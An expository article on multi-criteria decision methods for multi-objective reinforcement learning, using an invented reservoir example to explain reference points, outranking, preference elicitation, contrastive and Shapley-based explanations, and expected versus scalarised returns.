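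Andrzej Wierzbicki's *reference point* method, from 1982, uses targets that do not have to be attainable. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes how it works. The decision maker names a desired level $r_i$ for each objective, and the computer finds the policy with the highest value of

$$\min_i\, w_i\left(V_i^{\pi} - r_i\right) + \rho \sum_i w_i\left(V_i^{\pi} - r_i\right)$$

The first term works like the Chebyshev function, but measures the policy's worst result relative to these targets rather than to an ideal point. The second term, in which $\rho$ is very small, mainly breaks ties. The weights put the objectives on a common scale, so units matter here too.

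Suppose the council asks for 80% irrigation and 90% flood-free years, with both weights set to 1. C falls 6 points short on each objective. The largest shortfall for each of the other options is greater, at 10 points for B and E, 20 for D and 30 for A, so the method proposes C. The council may find 74% irrigation disappointing and change both targets to 85%. B then meets the irrigation target and misses the flood target by 5 points, while C misses the irrigation target by 11, so the method proposes B. The council can keep adjusting the targets until it is satisfied.

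Any single step allows almost no compensation, because a surplus on one objective does not offset a shortfall on another. The council makes its trade-offs by moving the targets. As with floors, it can reach any policy on the Pareto front, including C, by choosing suitable targets.

### Outranking

Bernard Roy doubted that decision makers have a utility function to discover. Słowiński summarises his view that their values are usually vague, incomplete and open to influence. A utility function also ranks any two options as better, worse or equal, so it cannot represent a council that is unable to compare them. And it assumes that a council indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is indifferent between A and C. But a council might not care about the difference between 80% and 81% flood-free years, or between 81% and 82%, and so on up to 95%, yet care a great deal about the difference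 between 80% and 95%.

Roy's *outranking* methods compare policies in pairs. Policy $a$ outranks policy $b$ if there is enough support for the claim that $a$ is at least as good, and no strong objection to it. In a simple version, each objective has a number of votes $w_i$, with a total of 1, and $a$ must pass two tests:

- The objectives on which $a$ is at least as good as $b$ must have a combined vote of at least $\lambda$, a threshold between 0.5 and 1.
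- On no objective may $a$ fall behind $b$ by as much as the *veto threshold*.

Suppose the council gives flooding a weight of 0.6 and irrigation a weight of 0.4, sets $\lambda$ at 0.6, and sets both vetoes at 20 points. C outranks B because it is better on flooding and only 11 points behind on irrigation. D outranks C for the same reason, with an irrigation gap of 14 points. But D does not outrank B, because it is 25 points behind on irrigation, which triggers the veto. B does not outrank D either, because only irrigation favours B and its weight is below $\lambda$, so the two are incomparable. B outranks A, and D outranks E.

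Roy's first method, ELECTRE I, turns these results into a shortlist. No policy on the list may outrank another, and each policy left off must be outranked by at least one on the list. Here the shortlist is B and D. C is left off because D outranks it, even though C outranks B. Outranking need not be transitive, so D can outrank C, and C can outrank B, without D outranking B.

Słowiński stresses that there is no compensation between objectives, because the weights are voting powers and do not multiply the scores. C would still outrank B if its lead on flooding were 1 point instead of 4. The method is limited when there are only two objectives, as in the reservoir example, because the objective with the larger vote decides every comparison and the other can only veto. It is more useful when several objectives can form different coalitions.

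### Comparisons in place of numbers

Each of these methods requires the council to provide numbers, which are hard to give. In 1967 Peter Fishburn counted twenty-four methods of estimating additive utilities. Słowiński favours asking people to judge whole options, because they are more confident making decisions than explaining them. A computer then searches for the value functions that fit their answers.

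Suppose the council says only that it prefers B to D. If its preferences follow a weighted sum, the weight on irrigation must be above 0.375, so only A or B can come first. Słowiński calls a preference *necessary* if it holds for every value function that fits the answers, and *possible* if it holds for at least one. Here, B is necessarily better than E, but C is only possibly better than D, because that requires a weight above 0.44. If the computer samples the remaining weights evenly, A comes first in 53% of cases and B in 47%. The next question is whether the council prefers A or B, and the answer settles the choice.

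Suppose the council prefers C to both B and D, so that no weighted sum fits its answers. Słowiński lists three responses: drop the answers that don't fit, accept some error, or use a more complex value function. Dropping answers would be a mistake here, because the council's preference is sensible and the model is too simple to represent it.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies comparisons to policies for sequences of decisions. Its method finds a benchmark policy that the user likes, uses further comparisons to estimate how much other policies are worth relative to it, and solves for the weights. The paper proves that the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The proof assumes a weighted sum, so the method could never return C from the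 invented table.

They also consider what to show the user. A single run can mislead, because a policy that alternates between good and bad runs may happen to produce a good one. They therefore represent each policy by a few example runs with probabilities, chosen so that their average matches the policy's value vector. In one of their examples, the road to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 3 hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so a model that scores only average time ranks it higher, but someone with a plane to catch may prefer the subway.

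### Preferences built into the reward

Engineers can also use MCDA before training. The council answers the swing questions, and the engineers use the resulting weights to combine the objectives into a single reward. But swing weighting needs the ranges of the scores, and before training nobody knows that irrigation will run from 60 to 95. The council would have to compare improvements that may not be attainable. Osika and colleagues also give a psychological reason for waiting until after training, citing research which suggests that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose.

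In *Multi-Attribute Utility Deep Reinforcement Learning method for Sequential Multi-Criteria Decision problems*, Nematollahi, Guitouni and colleagues (2026) train neural networks before they ask for weights, but do not produce a set of policies. Their example is a blueberry farm that hires and fires pruning workers over eight weeks. They train one network for each of three objectives: efficiency, pruning quality and job creation. After training, they convert the networks' estimates to a scale from 0 to 1, adjust them for the farmer's attitude to risk, and combine them in an additive model. Training a network took about 49 minutes, and combining the estimates for a new set of preferences took about 0.12 seconds.

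The faster method's combined figure may be higher than the farm can achieve, because each network estimates the future as if later decisions will serve its own objective. The efficiency estimate is based on thrifty hiring from next week on, while the jobs estimate is based on a full workforce, and no single policy can do both. In a candidate set, by contrast, all the scores in a row come from the same policy. The faster method also uses the networks' best and worst estimates to convert to a common scale, so the meaning of the farmer's weights depends on that range.

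### Interactive search

Interactive methods alternate between computing solutions and asking the decision maker for preferences, which suits problems where the full set is too large to compute or read through. Wierzbicki's method works this way when the decision maker moves the targets after seeing a solution. In NIMBUS, the decision maker looks at the current solution and says which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. A council looking at B might ask for more flood-free years and let irrigation fall as far as 70%, which would lead it to C.

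ParetoChat puts a language model between the decision maker and the computation. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model translates it into a weighted sum, a reference point, a set of limits or an order of priority. An optimiser then finds a solution, and the model explains the result. In one session about deliveries, the user asked for balance and got a solution that cost €9,000, with an average time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for around 30 minutes and got 34, for €25,000. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between and got 35 minutes for €14,000.

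Ceyhan tested ParetoChat on standard optimisation problems with two to four objectives, using a second language model as the decision maker. This model could get the value of each solution from a hidden value function, but could not see the function itself. It had to evaluate 5 to 7 solutions on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with NIMBUS and a reference point method. Ceyhan measured quality by a gap that is 0 for the best solution on the Pareto front and 1 for the worst. On two-objective problems with a linear value function, ParetoChat had the smallest gap, 0.008, against 0.010 for NIMBUS and 0.028 for the reference point method. With a non-linear function, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. With three objectives, for example, its gap was 0.033, against 0.007 for the reference point method.

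On three-objective problems with a linear function, ParetoChat found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan instructed the decision-making model to go through at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat found it in 9 of 30, but this required looking at nearly twice as many solutions. People may not be willing to go through that many rounds.

In a trial on past data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay, and each time the language model set up a weighted sum that still gave some weight to other objectives. It made delay the top priority only when the user named the technical method. The mistake did little harm, because the total delay was 285 minutes both before and after the correction. But a user who did not know the technical term could not have corrected the mistake, and might not have noticed it unless the system displayed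 its settings, as ParetoChat does. The company's software also accepts only weighted sums and priorities, so it could not produce some compromises like C, however well the user described them.

Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, address the related concern that decision makers cannot see what a system has concluded about them. In their method, the decision maker chooses between two solutions at a time, and the system uses these choices to learn a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the scores. The tree then guides the search towards the region the decision maker seems to prefer.

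In the reservoir example, suppose the council prefers C to B, C to D, and B to D. The method builds the tree by trying different dividing points on the irrigation scores. For each comparison, it counts +1 if the winner is above the dividing point and the loser below, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are on the same side. The dividing point's score is the average of these counts, ignoring the sign. A division at 67 separates D from B and C and scores 2/3. A division at 79.5 separates B from the other two and scores 0, because the winner is above it in one comparison and below it in another. The method therefore divides at 67 first, sets aside the two comparisons this settles, and then divides at 79.5 to settle the third. The preferred region lies between 67 and 79.5, where C is, which no weighted sum could have expressed.

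Quadt and colleagues tested the method with 50 artificial decision makers for each problem, which answered 8 to 20 comparisons depending on the number of objectives. They measured how good the best solution in the final set was for the decision maker. With five objectives, their method did significantly better than an earlier tree-based method in 72 of 80 cases, and better than a method whose preference model people cannot read in 52 of 80. But the average quality of its final set was worse than that of the unreadable model in 55 of the 80.

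The same type of search, run without any preferences, found a better solution than any of the three methods that rely on the decision maker's answers to questions. The new method's best solution was typically 7% worse with four objectives and 22% worse with five, and the other two methods had much larger gaps. Asking questions early can steer the search away from the best compromise. But the search without preferences returns a broad set, and the decision maker still has to find the good solution in it.

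A readable model can also mislead. In a car design problem with three objectives to minimise, the tree's rule for preferred designs required a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms, although nobody wanted a heavy car. The rule appeared because the heavier cars among the best designs tended to have better crash protection. A decision maker who reads the rule as a preference for weight would draw the wrong conclusion, and any explanation that a system generates from such a model can mislead in the same way.

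### How well people choose

The tests of ParetoChat and the decision tree used artificial decision makers, which do not get tired or change their minds. Radiotherapy is one field where people choose from similar sets. The treatment has to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it, and these aims conflict. A solver computes each plan for one patient instead of learning a policy by trial and error, so the evidence is relevant to how people choose, but not to how well learning works.

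Clinics have divided the work in the same way as the council and its engineers. According to the pilot study *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, specialist planners usually turn a physician's written prescription into a plan and settle conflicts between its goals. The physician often sees the result for the first time when asked to approve it. Many physicians accept a plan that meets the prescribed goals, though they might have preferred a different compromise had they known it was possible.

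Software now lets users explore alternative treatment plans. *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions* describes a system that computes a database of Pareto-optimal plans for each patient. The user moves through the plans and watches the trade-offs change. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, the user moves sliders and the displayed dose distribution updates immediately. An earlier version handled one trade-off at a time, typically with five plans for each. The available alternatives still depend on earlier decisions. In the head and neck study *Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan*, the software builds them around a starting plan and a selection of objectives.

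Choosing can be difficult even when the alternatives are available. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that this step varies appreciably with the physician's experience, and describes the decision as demanding for inexperienced physicians. Physicians also tend to concentrate on the tumour and the critical organs and pay less attention to tissue that has no stated goal. Two physicians may reasonably weigh the same organs differently, so variation alone does not prove that anyone chose badly. The link with experience is more worrying because it suggests that some of the variation comes from difficulty with the task.

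Ceyhan cites a 1997 review by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who found that people using interactive methods make mistakes, return to options they had rejected, and often stop after a few rounds. Their final choice can depend on where they started, possibly because losses affect them more than gains. Suppose the council weighs the two percentages equally but counts every point lost as 2.5 points. Moving from A to B gains 20 points of flood-free years and loses 10 of irrigation, which counts as 25, so the council stays with A. Moving from D to B gains 25 points and loses 15, which counts as 37.5, so it stays with D. If it starts with B, it stays there too, so the order in which the engineers present the policies could decide the outcome.

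People's choices do not always fit a utility function either. Słowiński gives an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People typically choose a certain $48,000 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $55,000, a 66% chance of $48,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also choose a 33% chance of $55,000 over a 34% chance of $48,000. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $48,000 removed from each side, so nobody who maximises expected utility would make both choices. The appeal of certainty might also lead a council to favour a policy that guaranteed no floods more strongly than its answers about smaller improvements would imply.

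Osika and colleagues note that even three or four objectives can overwhelm a decision maker, and that charts help only up to a point because there seems to be a limit to how many dimensions people can consider at once. Physicians repeat the task with many patients and can look at a picture of the dose. A council that chooses a dam policy once in ten years is more like the physician with little experience, and has only a table of percentages.

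## Explaining why one policy was chosen over another

Suppose the invented council chooses policy B, and a family on the shore asks why it did not choose C, which has more years without flooding. The family is asking for a *contrastive explanation*, which gives the reason for choosing one option over a named alternative.

As with the farmer's question about A, the answer has to include both the trade-off and the preference behind it. C would raise flood-free years by 4 points but cut irrigation by 11, and the council did not think the gain was worth the loss.

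The council could easily answer a different question by mistake. If it reads out B's scores, it describes B but leaves out C. If it argues that several farms are close to bankruptcy and that insurance covers most flood damage, it justifies the high weight it gives to water. The family may want that justification too.

If the council's preference is a weighted sum, each policy it rejects also reveals a limit on how much irrigation it would exchange for one point of flood-free years.

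| Rejected policy (invented) | Change in flood-free years from B | Change in irrigation from B | Implied worth of one flood-free point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | +10 | more than 0.5 points of irrigation |
| C | +4 | −11 | less than 2.75 points of irrigation |
| D | +15 | −25 | less than 1.67 points of irrigation |

The family can compare these limits with its own view. If it thinks a flood-free point is worth 2 points of irrigation, it agrees with the council about C but disagrees about D. *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (Misitano, 2024) defines one type of explanation as a description of how certain inputs relate to an output, which may let a person change the input and get a better result. Here the input is the preference and the output is the chosen policy.

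### Finding an alternative to compare

The family could name C because the invented table has only five rows. People who face hundreds of policies, or just one, may not know which alternative to ask about. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a way to find alternatives automatically. Its example is a robot that drives through a building and tries to limit travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

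The robot's planner first finds the policy with the best weighted sum. It then takes each objective in turn, requires an improvement on it, and finds the best policy that meets the requirement. With scores for which higher is better, the search for a policy that improves objective $i$ is

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \sum_{j\neq i} w_j V_j^{\pi'} + \varepsilon V_i^{\pi'} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} + \delta_i$$

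Here $\pi$ is the chosen policy, $\delta_i$ is the smallest improvement to consider, and $\varepsilon$ is a small weight that keeps objective $i$ in the sum.

Suppose the council's engineers apply this to B with a minimum improvement of 1 point. C, D and E all have at least 81% flood-free years, and C has the most irrigation of the three, so the method picks C. Only A has at least 86% irrigation, so the method also picks A. The planner then fills in a sentence template for each alternative with the gain, the loss and the reason for rejection:

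- Policy C would add 4 points of flood-free years but lose 11 points of irrigation. The gain is not worth the loss.
- Policy A would add 10 points of irrigation but lose 20 points of flood-free years. The gain is not worth the loss.

If no policy scores better than the chosen one on an objective, the explanation is that the chosen policy's score is already the best possible. The method can find C, which no weighted sum selects, because the required improvement rules out B.

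The result depends on $\delta_i$. If the engineers require 5 more points of flood-free years, only D qualifies, and the family hears about a gain of 15 points and a loss of 25. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small value can produce an alternative almost identical to the chosen policy. A large one may rule out every alternative, so they suggest a soft requirement, where the planner accepts a smaller improvement but incurs a penalty for the shortfall. They also suggest letting a user's question set the value. For example, the family might ask what they would have to give up to get 90% flood-free years, and the planner would present policy D.

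A small value can also leave out the policy that someone would prefer. Suppose the family gives irrigation a weight of 0.3 and flood-free years 0.7. D then scores 84.5, B 81.5, C 81 and A 70.5, but a family that hears only about C and A would conclude that B suits it best.

The wording of an explanation depends on the objective. Sukkerd and colleagues report travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so they count the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" and leave out the penalty points used in planning. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) applies the same kind of template to learned policies, using a simulated robot as its example. One sentence in its explanations gives "the expected alive bonus" as 150, which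 means little to anyone who doesn't know how the engineers wrote the reward.

### A test with 99 people

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people judge if a plan suits a given preference. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a cost profile, a list of prices such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own preference. The study had 48 questions, three scenarios for each of 16 profiles. To check that they understood the task, participants also had to calculate the cost of each plan and answer an easy question.

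In each scenario, participants saw the robot's proposed route on a map and its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. In half of the scenarios, the route was the best for the participant's priorities, and in the other half, the robot had planned with different priorities. Participants decided whether the route was the best available and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A control group of 49 people received only the map and estimates. The other 50 also received contrastive explanations, with one to three alternatives.

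The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues also describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. For a typical participant and question, their regression implies these rates of correct answers:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
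|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, participants recognised a plan that did not suit them about half of the time, which is no better than chance. Explanations helped considerably, but participants still missed about a quarter of these plans.

Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74). A mismatch in priorities made people less accurate but had no detectable effect on their confidence. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into a score from −4 to +4, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points (interval 1.03 to 2.42).

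The experiment does not show which part of the explanation helped. The control group saw no alternatives, while the other group saw alternatives, their scores and a sentence rejecting each one. Participants had prices, so they could have worked out the cost of each alternative and ignored the robot's reasons. A third group that saw the alternatives without those reasons would have shown whether the reasons helped. The task was also easier than the family's, because participants had exact prices and few people could put an exact price on a flood.

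Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate seven ways of explaining a robot's route, including no explanation. Adding a reason to a move, such as that it leads to the shortest route, raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. Explaining only the most consequential moves saved time but lowered understanding. The version that combined all the features did not raise understanding as the researchers had predicted, although their abstract is more positive. These ratings are weaker evidence than the robot study's right and wrong answers, because people can feel they understand something when they do not.

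### Explaining one action through separate rewards

A farmer might instead ask why the gates opened on a particular morning. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues compares whole policies, whereas *reward decomposition* compares two actions in one situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it splits the reward, and the value expected from each action, into parts with a meaning:

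$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Each $Q_c^{\pi}$ is the part that comes from one type of reward, such as avoided flooding. All the parts are calculated for the same later policy. This avoids the problem with the blueberry farm in the previous section, where each estimate was calculated as if later decisions would serve its own objective.

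To explain why the system preferred one action to another, the engineers subtract each part of the rejected action's expected reward from the same part of the chosen action's. The invented numbers below show how opening the gates instead of keeping them shut might change the expected rewards.

| Type of reward (invented) | Opening the gates compared with keeping them shut |
|---|---|
| Avoided flooding | +6 |
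| Electricity | +3 |
| Irrigation | −4 |
| Lake level | −1 |
| Total | +4 |

A bar chart can show these differences. If there are too many bars to take in, the engineers can give a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages add up to 5 and avoided flooding alone is worth 6, so the engineers need to tell the farmer only that opening the gates reduced flooding by enough to outweigh all the disadvantages.

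The parts must share a unit to be added together, so each bar already includes its weight. A tall bar for flooding could therefore reflect a large estimate or a large weight, the same ambiguity as in the robot's single figure for the vase and the dog. The farmer needs the unweighted estimates to tell which.

The evidence from user studies is mixed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood a program playing a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw maps of the program's attention, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

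In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants had the narrower task of comparing types of reward and judging which a program prioritized. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both a driving task and a Pac-Man game. Adding a summary of the program's behaviour did not help further, except perhaps in the driving task when the types of reward differed only slightly. This task is closer to what the farmer needs, which is to find out what the controller prioritizes. But according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explanations based on rewards need further steps before people can act on them.

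### Explaining the effect of a target

Decision makers may also want to know how their stated preferences led to a result. In the previous section, the council asked for 80% irrigation and 90% flood-free years, and the reference point method proposed C, with only 74% irrigation. Misitano presents R-XIMO, a method that explains such results and suggests how to change the targets.

R-XIMO uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a team's payout among its members. Here the members are the council's targets and the payout is one score of the proposed policy. Mischek and Musliu, in *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling*, give the general formula for a set $N$ of $n$ members:

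$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right)$$

The payout for a group $S$ is $v(S)$, so the formula averages what member $i$ adds over every order in which the members could join. To find the payout when a target is missing, R-XIMO substitutes values from a background set, usually the approximate Pareto front, and averages the results. With policies A, B, C and D as the background, the reference point method gives these averages:

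| Targets set by the council (invented) | Average irrigation in the proposed policies (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 78.5 |
| Irrigation at 80 | 82.25 |
| Flood-free years at 90 | 76 |
| Both | 74 |

The irrigation target raises irrigation by 3.75 points if it comes first and lowers it by 2 if it comes second, for an average effect of about +0.9. The flood target lowers irrigation by 2.5 points if it comes first and by 8.25 if it comes second, for an average of about −5.4. Together, the two averages account for the fall in irrigation from 78.5 to 74.

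The flood target is therefore the main reason for the low irrigation score. A council that wants more irrigation should lower the flood target and raise the irrigation target. The council did this in the previous section when it changed both targets to 85, and the method then proposed B, with 85% irrigation.

In the R-XIMO paper's simulated tests, this kind of advice improved the objective in question about 70 to 80% of the time. Raising only that objective's target worked about as often, but following the full advice gave larger improvements. A forestry expert who tried the method liked its short suggestions but skipped the explanations because they were too long.

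Mischek and Musliu extended the idea to weights and tested it on schedules for industrial laboratories, with five objectives. They set a missing objective's weight to 0, so they need no background set. The advice was to raise the weight of the objective the user wanted to improve and lower the weight of the one that held it back most. Following this advice improved the chosen objective in 39.4% of trials. In 81.4% of trials, it did as well as any change that raised at most one weight and lowered at most one other.

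These two figures are compatible because changing the weights often doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the invented council's weights are 0.4 on irrigation and 0.6 on flood-free years. Following the advice, it multiplies the first by 1.5 and divides the second by 1.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4, but B is still the best policy.

Two schedulers tried a version of the tool that marked these effects with arrows, and both had to ask what the arrows meant. Once they knew, they agreed that the feature would help them adjust the weights. The laboratory now uses an updated version with written suggestions.

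A more recent system uses a language model to turn such values into explanations in ordinary language. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains the recommended settings for a machine that crushes ore. In one example, the system recommended lowering the pressure by 3 bar. A target for a slightly coarser product accounted for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore offset about 0.5 bar of that.

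In informal feedback, two process engineers and a specialist in the machine found the explanations helpful, but they looked for the recommendation first and skipped the detailed breakdown. The raw Shapley values did not help people unfamiliar with the method, so the researchers removed them. A value such as "−5.4" would probably not help a council either. A sentence saying that the council's flood target was the main reason for the low irrigation score might work better.

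### Breaking a comparison into swaps

The council can explain its preference for B over C in one sentence when there are only two objectives, but with more it may have to weigh several gains and losses at once. Khaled Belahcène, Christophe Labreuche and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, break such comparisons into steps that each involve only two criteria.

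Suppose the engineers add two invented objectives, electricity and days suitable for boating, both as percentages. The explanation starts from C and reaches B through an imaginary policy:

| Policy (invented) | Irrigation | Flood-free years | Electricity | Boating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 74 | 84 | 55 | 60 |
| Imaginary | 85 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

In the first step, a gain of 11 points in irrigation outweighs a loss of 4 points in flood-free years. In the second, a gain of 10 points in boating outweighs a loss of 5 points in electricity. If the council accepts both steps, it should prefer B to C. With even swaps, the council would instead choose by finding changes of exactly equal value.

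The steps do not require exact weights, because each one must hold for every value function that fits the council's earlier answers. Słowiński calls this a *necessary* preference. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can also say which step is wrong. For example, the family might accept exchanging electricity for boating but reject exchanging flood protection for irrigation.

Like the additive models in the previous section, the method assumes that the objectives are independent, so the first step may fail if the farms pump their water with electricity from the dam. There is also no general limit on how many steps an explanation may need, although explanations stay short when each criterion has only two levels. These mathematical results do not show whether people find the steps convincing. Sukkerd and colleagues noted in 2020 that work on explaining multi-criteria choices outside sequential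 planning lacked user studies.

### Does "not worth it" explain anything?

The main objection to these explanations is that they are circular. Suppose a planner ranks the policies by a weighted sum, with a weight of $w$ on irrigation. The claim that 4 points of flood protection are not worth 11 points of irrigation then means

$$11w > 4(1-w)$$

This is also the condition for the planner to rank B above C, so the explanation in effect restates the ranking without giving the family a reason for it.

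A template can also produce such a sentence for any weights, including bad ones. In the previous section, equal weights selected A when the engineers measured irrigation in millions of cubic metres. The template would then generate the explanation that B's 20 extra points of flood-free years are not worth the irrigation lost by giving up A. This sentence reads as well as the one about B and C, but it results from a careless choice of unit.

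The objection applies only to the explanation's sentence about worth. The existence of C, its gain of 4 points and its loss of 11 are facts about the reservoir that do not follow from the weights. The family could not have worked them out from B's scores, and such facts may be what helped people most in the robot study.

That sentence can still be useful if the decision maker set the weights, because it then makes a claim about their preferences that could be false. A council that answered the swing questions compared improvements of 35 points and never considered 4 points against 11. The sentence shows what its answers imply for a particular pair of policies, which it may not have foreseen. If the council disagrees, either its answers were wrong or a weighted sum does not fit its preferences. The council could also catch the mistake with the units, because it would not recognise the stated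 preference as its own.

The sentence can also help people who did not set the weights, provided they can contest those weights. Participants in the robot study were in a similar position. The robot's priorities sometimes differed from their own, and the explanations helped them notice. Misitano (2025) makes the related point that decision makers can use explanations to change the preferences they gave and get a more desirable result.

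To contest the weights effectively, the family also needs to know which policy a change would produce. As the weight on irrigation falls, D overtakes B before C does, so a family that persuades the council to care more about flooding would get D, with 25 points less irrigation than B. Comparing only B and C would wrongly suggest that the family would get C. An explanation that invites people to challenge the weights should include the policy that would replace the current one.

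The sentence is false if the council chose in a different way. Suppose it chose C because it insists on at least 82% flood-free years, and B does not meet that minimum. The explanation should then give the minimum as the reason. A template based on a weighted sum would instead produce the explanation that B's 11 extra points of irrigation are not worth 4 points of flood protection, even though the council never compared the two.

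Such an explanation is also false if nobody made the judgement. When engineers adjust a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable, the final weights imply a rate of exchange between floods and irrigation, but the council may never have considered it. An accurate explanation would include the rate and the fact that it came from the engineers' tuning.

If the family can neither set the weights nor challenge them, the objection succeeds. The family learns only that others have decided the gain is not worth the loss. It still needs to know why the council values irrigation as it does, how much a flood harms the households on the shore, and whether anyone will compensate them. The council has to answer those questions, because the answers are not in the policies or their scores.

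## What a policy's scores leave out

An explanation of why the council chose B over C can only be as good as the scores it relies on. Each score in the invented table is an average, so it does not show how much individual runs differ. It is also an estimate, so it may be wrong. Two policies with nearly the same scores may also operate the dam in very different ways.

### Averages and single outcomes

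The lottery from the first section, which runs B with probability 0.56 and D otherwise, dominates C on average, scoring 74 and 86.6 to C's 74 and 84. But the draw happens only once, and the reservoir then runs on either B, which scores 85 and 80, or D, which scores 60 and 95.

This matters to a council that requires at least 82% flood-free years. Suppose the council values a result at its irrigation score if the result meets that minimum, and at 0 otherwise. The lottery's average scores meet the minimum, so they are valued at 74, the same as C. But the actual result is valued at 0 if the draw picks B and 60 if it picks D, for an average of only 26.4. If the council raises the probability of B to 0.86, the lottery's average scores become 81.5 for irrigation and 82.1% for flood-free years. Judged by these averages, the lottery is 7.5 points better than C, but its actual result falls below the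 minimum 86% of the time.

The two calculations differ in when they apply the utility function $u$. Let $\mathbf{G}^{\pi}$ be the list of scores from a single run of policy $\pi$, so that the value vector is its average. Then

$$\text{utility of the average} = u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\right]\right), \qquad \text{average utility} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\right)\right]$$

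The technical literature calls the first *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. They are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With other utility functions they can rank the same options in opposite orders. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, shows this with two lotteries and the utility function $u = x_1^2 + x_2^2$:

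| Lottery | Possible results | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) or (2, 3), equally likely | **18** | 19 |
| Second | (1, 3) nine times in ten, (10, 2) otherwise | 12.02 | **19.4** |

The rare result of (10, 2) is worth 104, which makes up for the nine times in ten when the second lottery is worth only 10. If the scores are averaged before they are squared, the score on the first objective is only 1.9, and the advantage disappears.

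### Choosing between the two calculations

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends judging a policy by the utility of its average result when someone will use it many times and the results add up. It recommends using the average of each run's utility when they will use the policy only a few times or the results do not add up, for instance because each run serves a different person.

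Take the delivery company whose utility is the smaller of its two clients' totals. Suppose its van can either make 5 deliveries a day to each client, or save driving time by picking one client at random each morning and making 15 deliveries there. The second plan averages 7.5 deliveries a day to each client. If the company delivers furniture, the totals even out over a year and both clients do better. If it delivers hot meals, one client gets no meals each day, so the plan's daily utility is 0.

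Hayes gives the example of a power station with a limit on its emissions. Under an annual limit, the average matters because clean days make up for dirty ones, but a daily limit has to be met every day. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) similarly points out that each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over everyone who has the treatment.

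In the invented reservoir example, an insurer that covers every house on the shore for decades can work with averages, but a family with one house can't, and neither can a farmer who would go bankrupt after a single dry year. If the council uses averages, it treats the family's and the farmer's losses as if later gains could repay them.

Uncertain results can be summarised by something other than their average. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) covers such alternatives outside reinforcement learning. A cautious council might look at the worst decade in its simulations, for example. It would still have to choose between taking the worst score on each objective separately, which could combine the poor irrigation of a drought with the floods of a wet decade, and calculating each decade's utility and taking the lowest.

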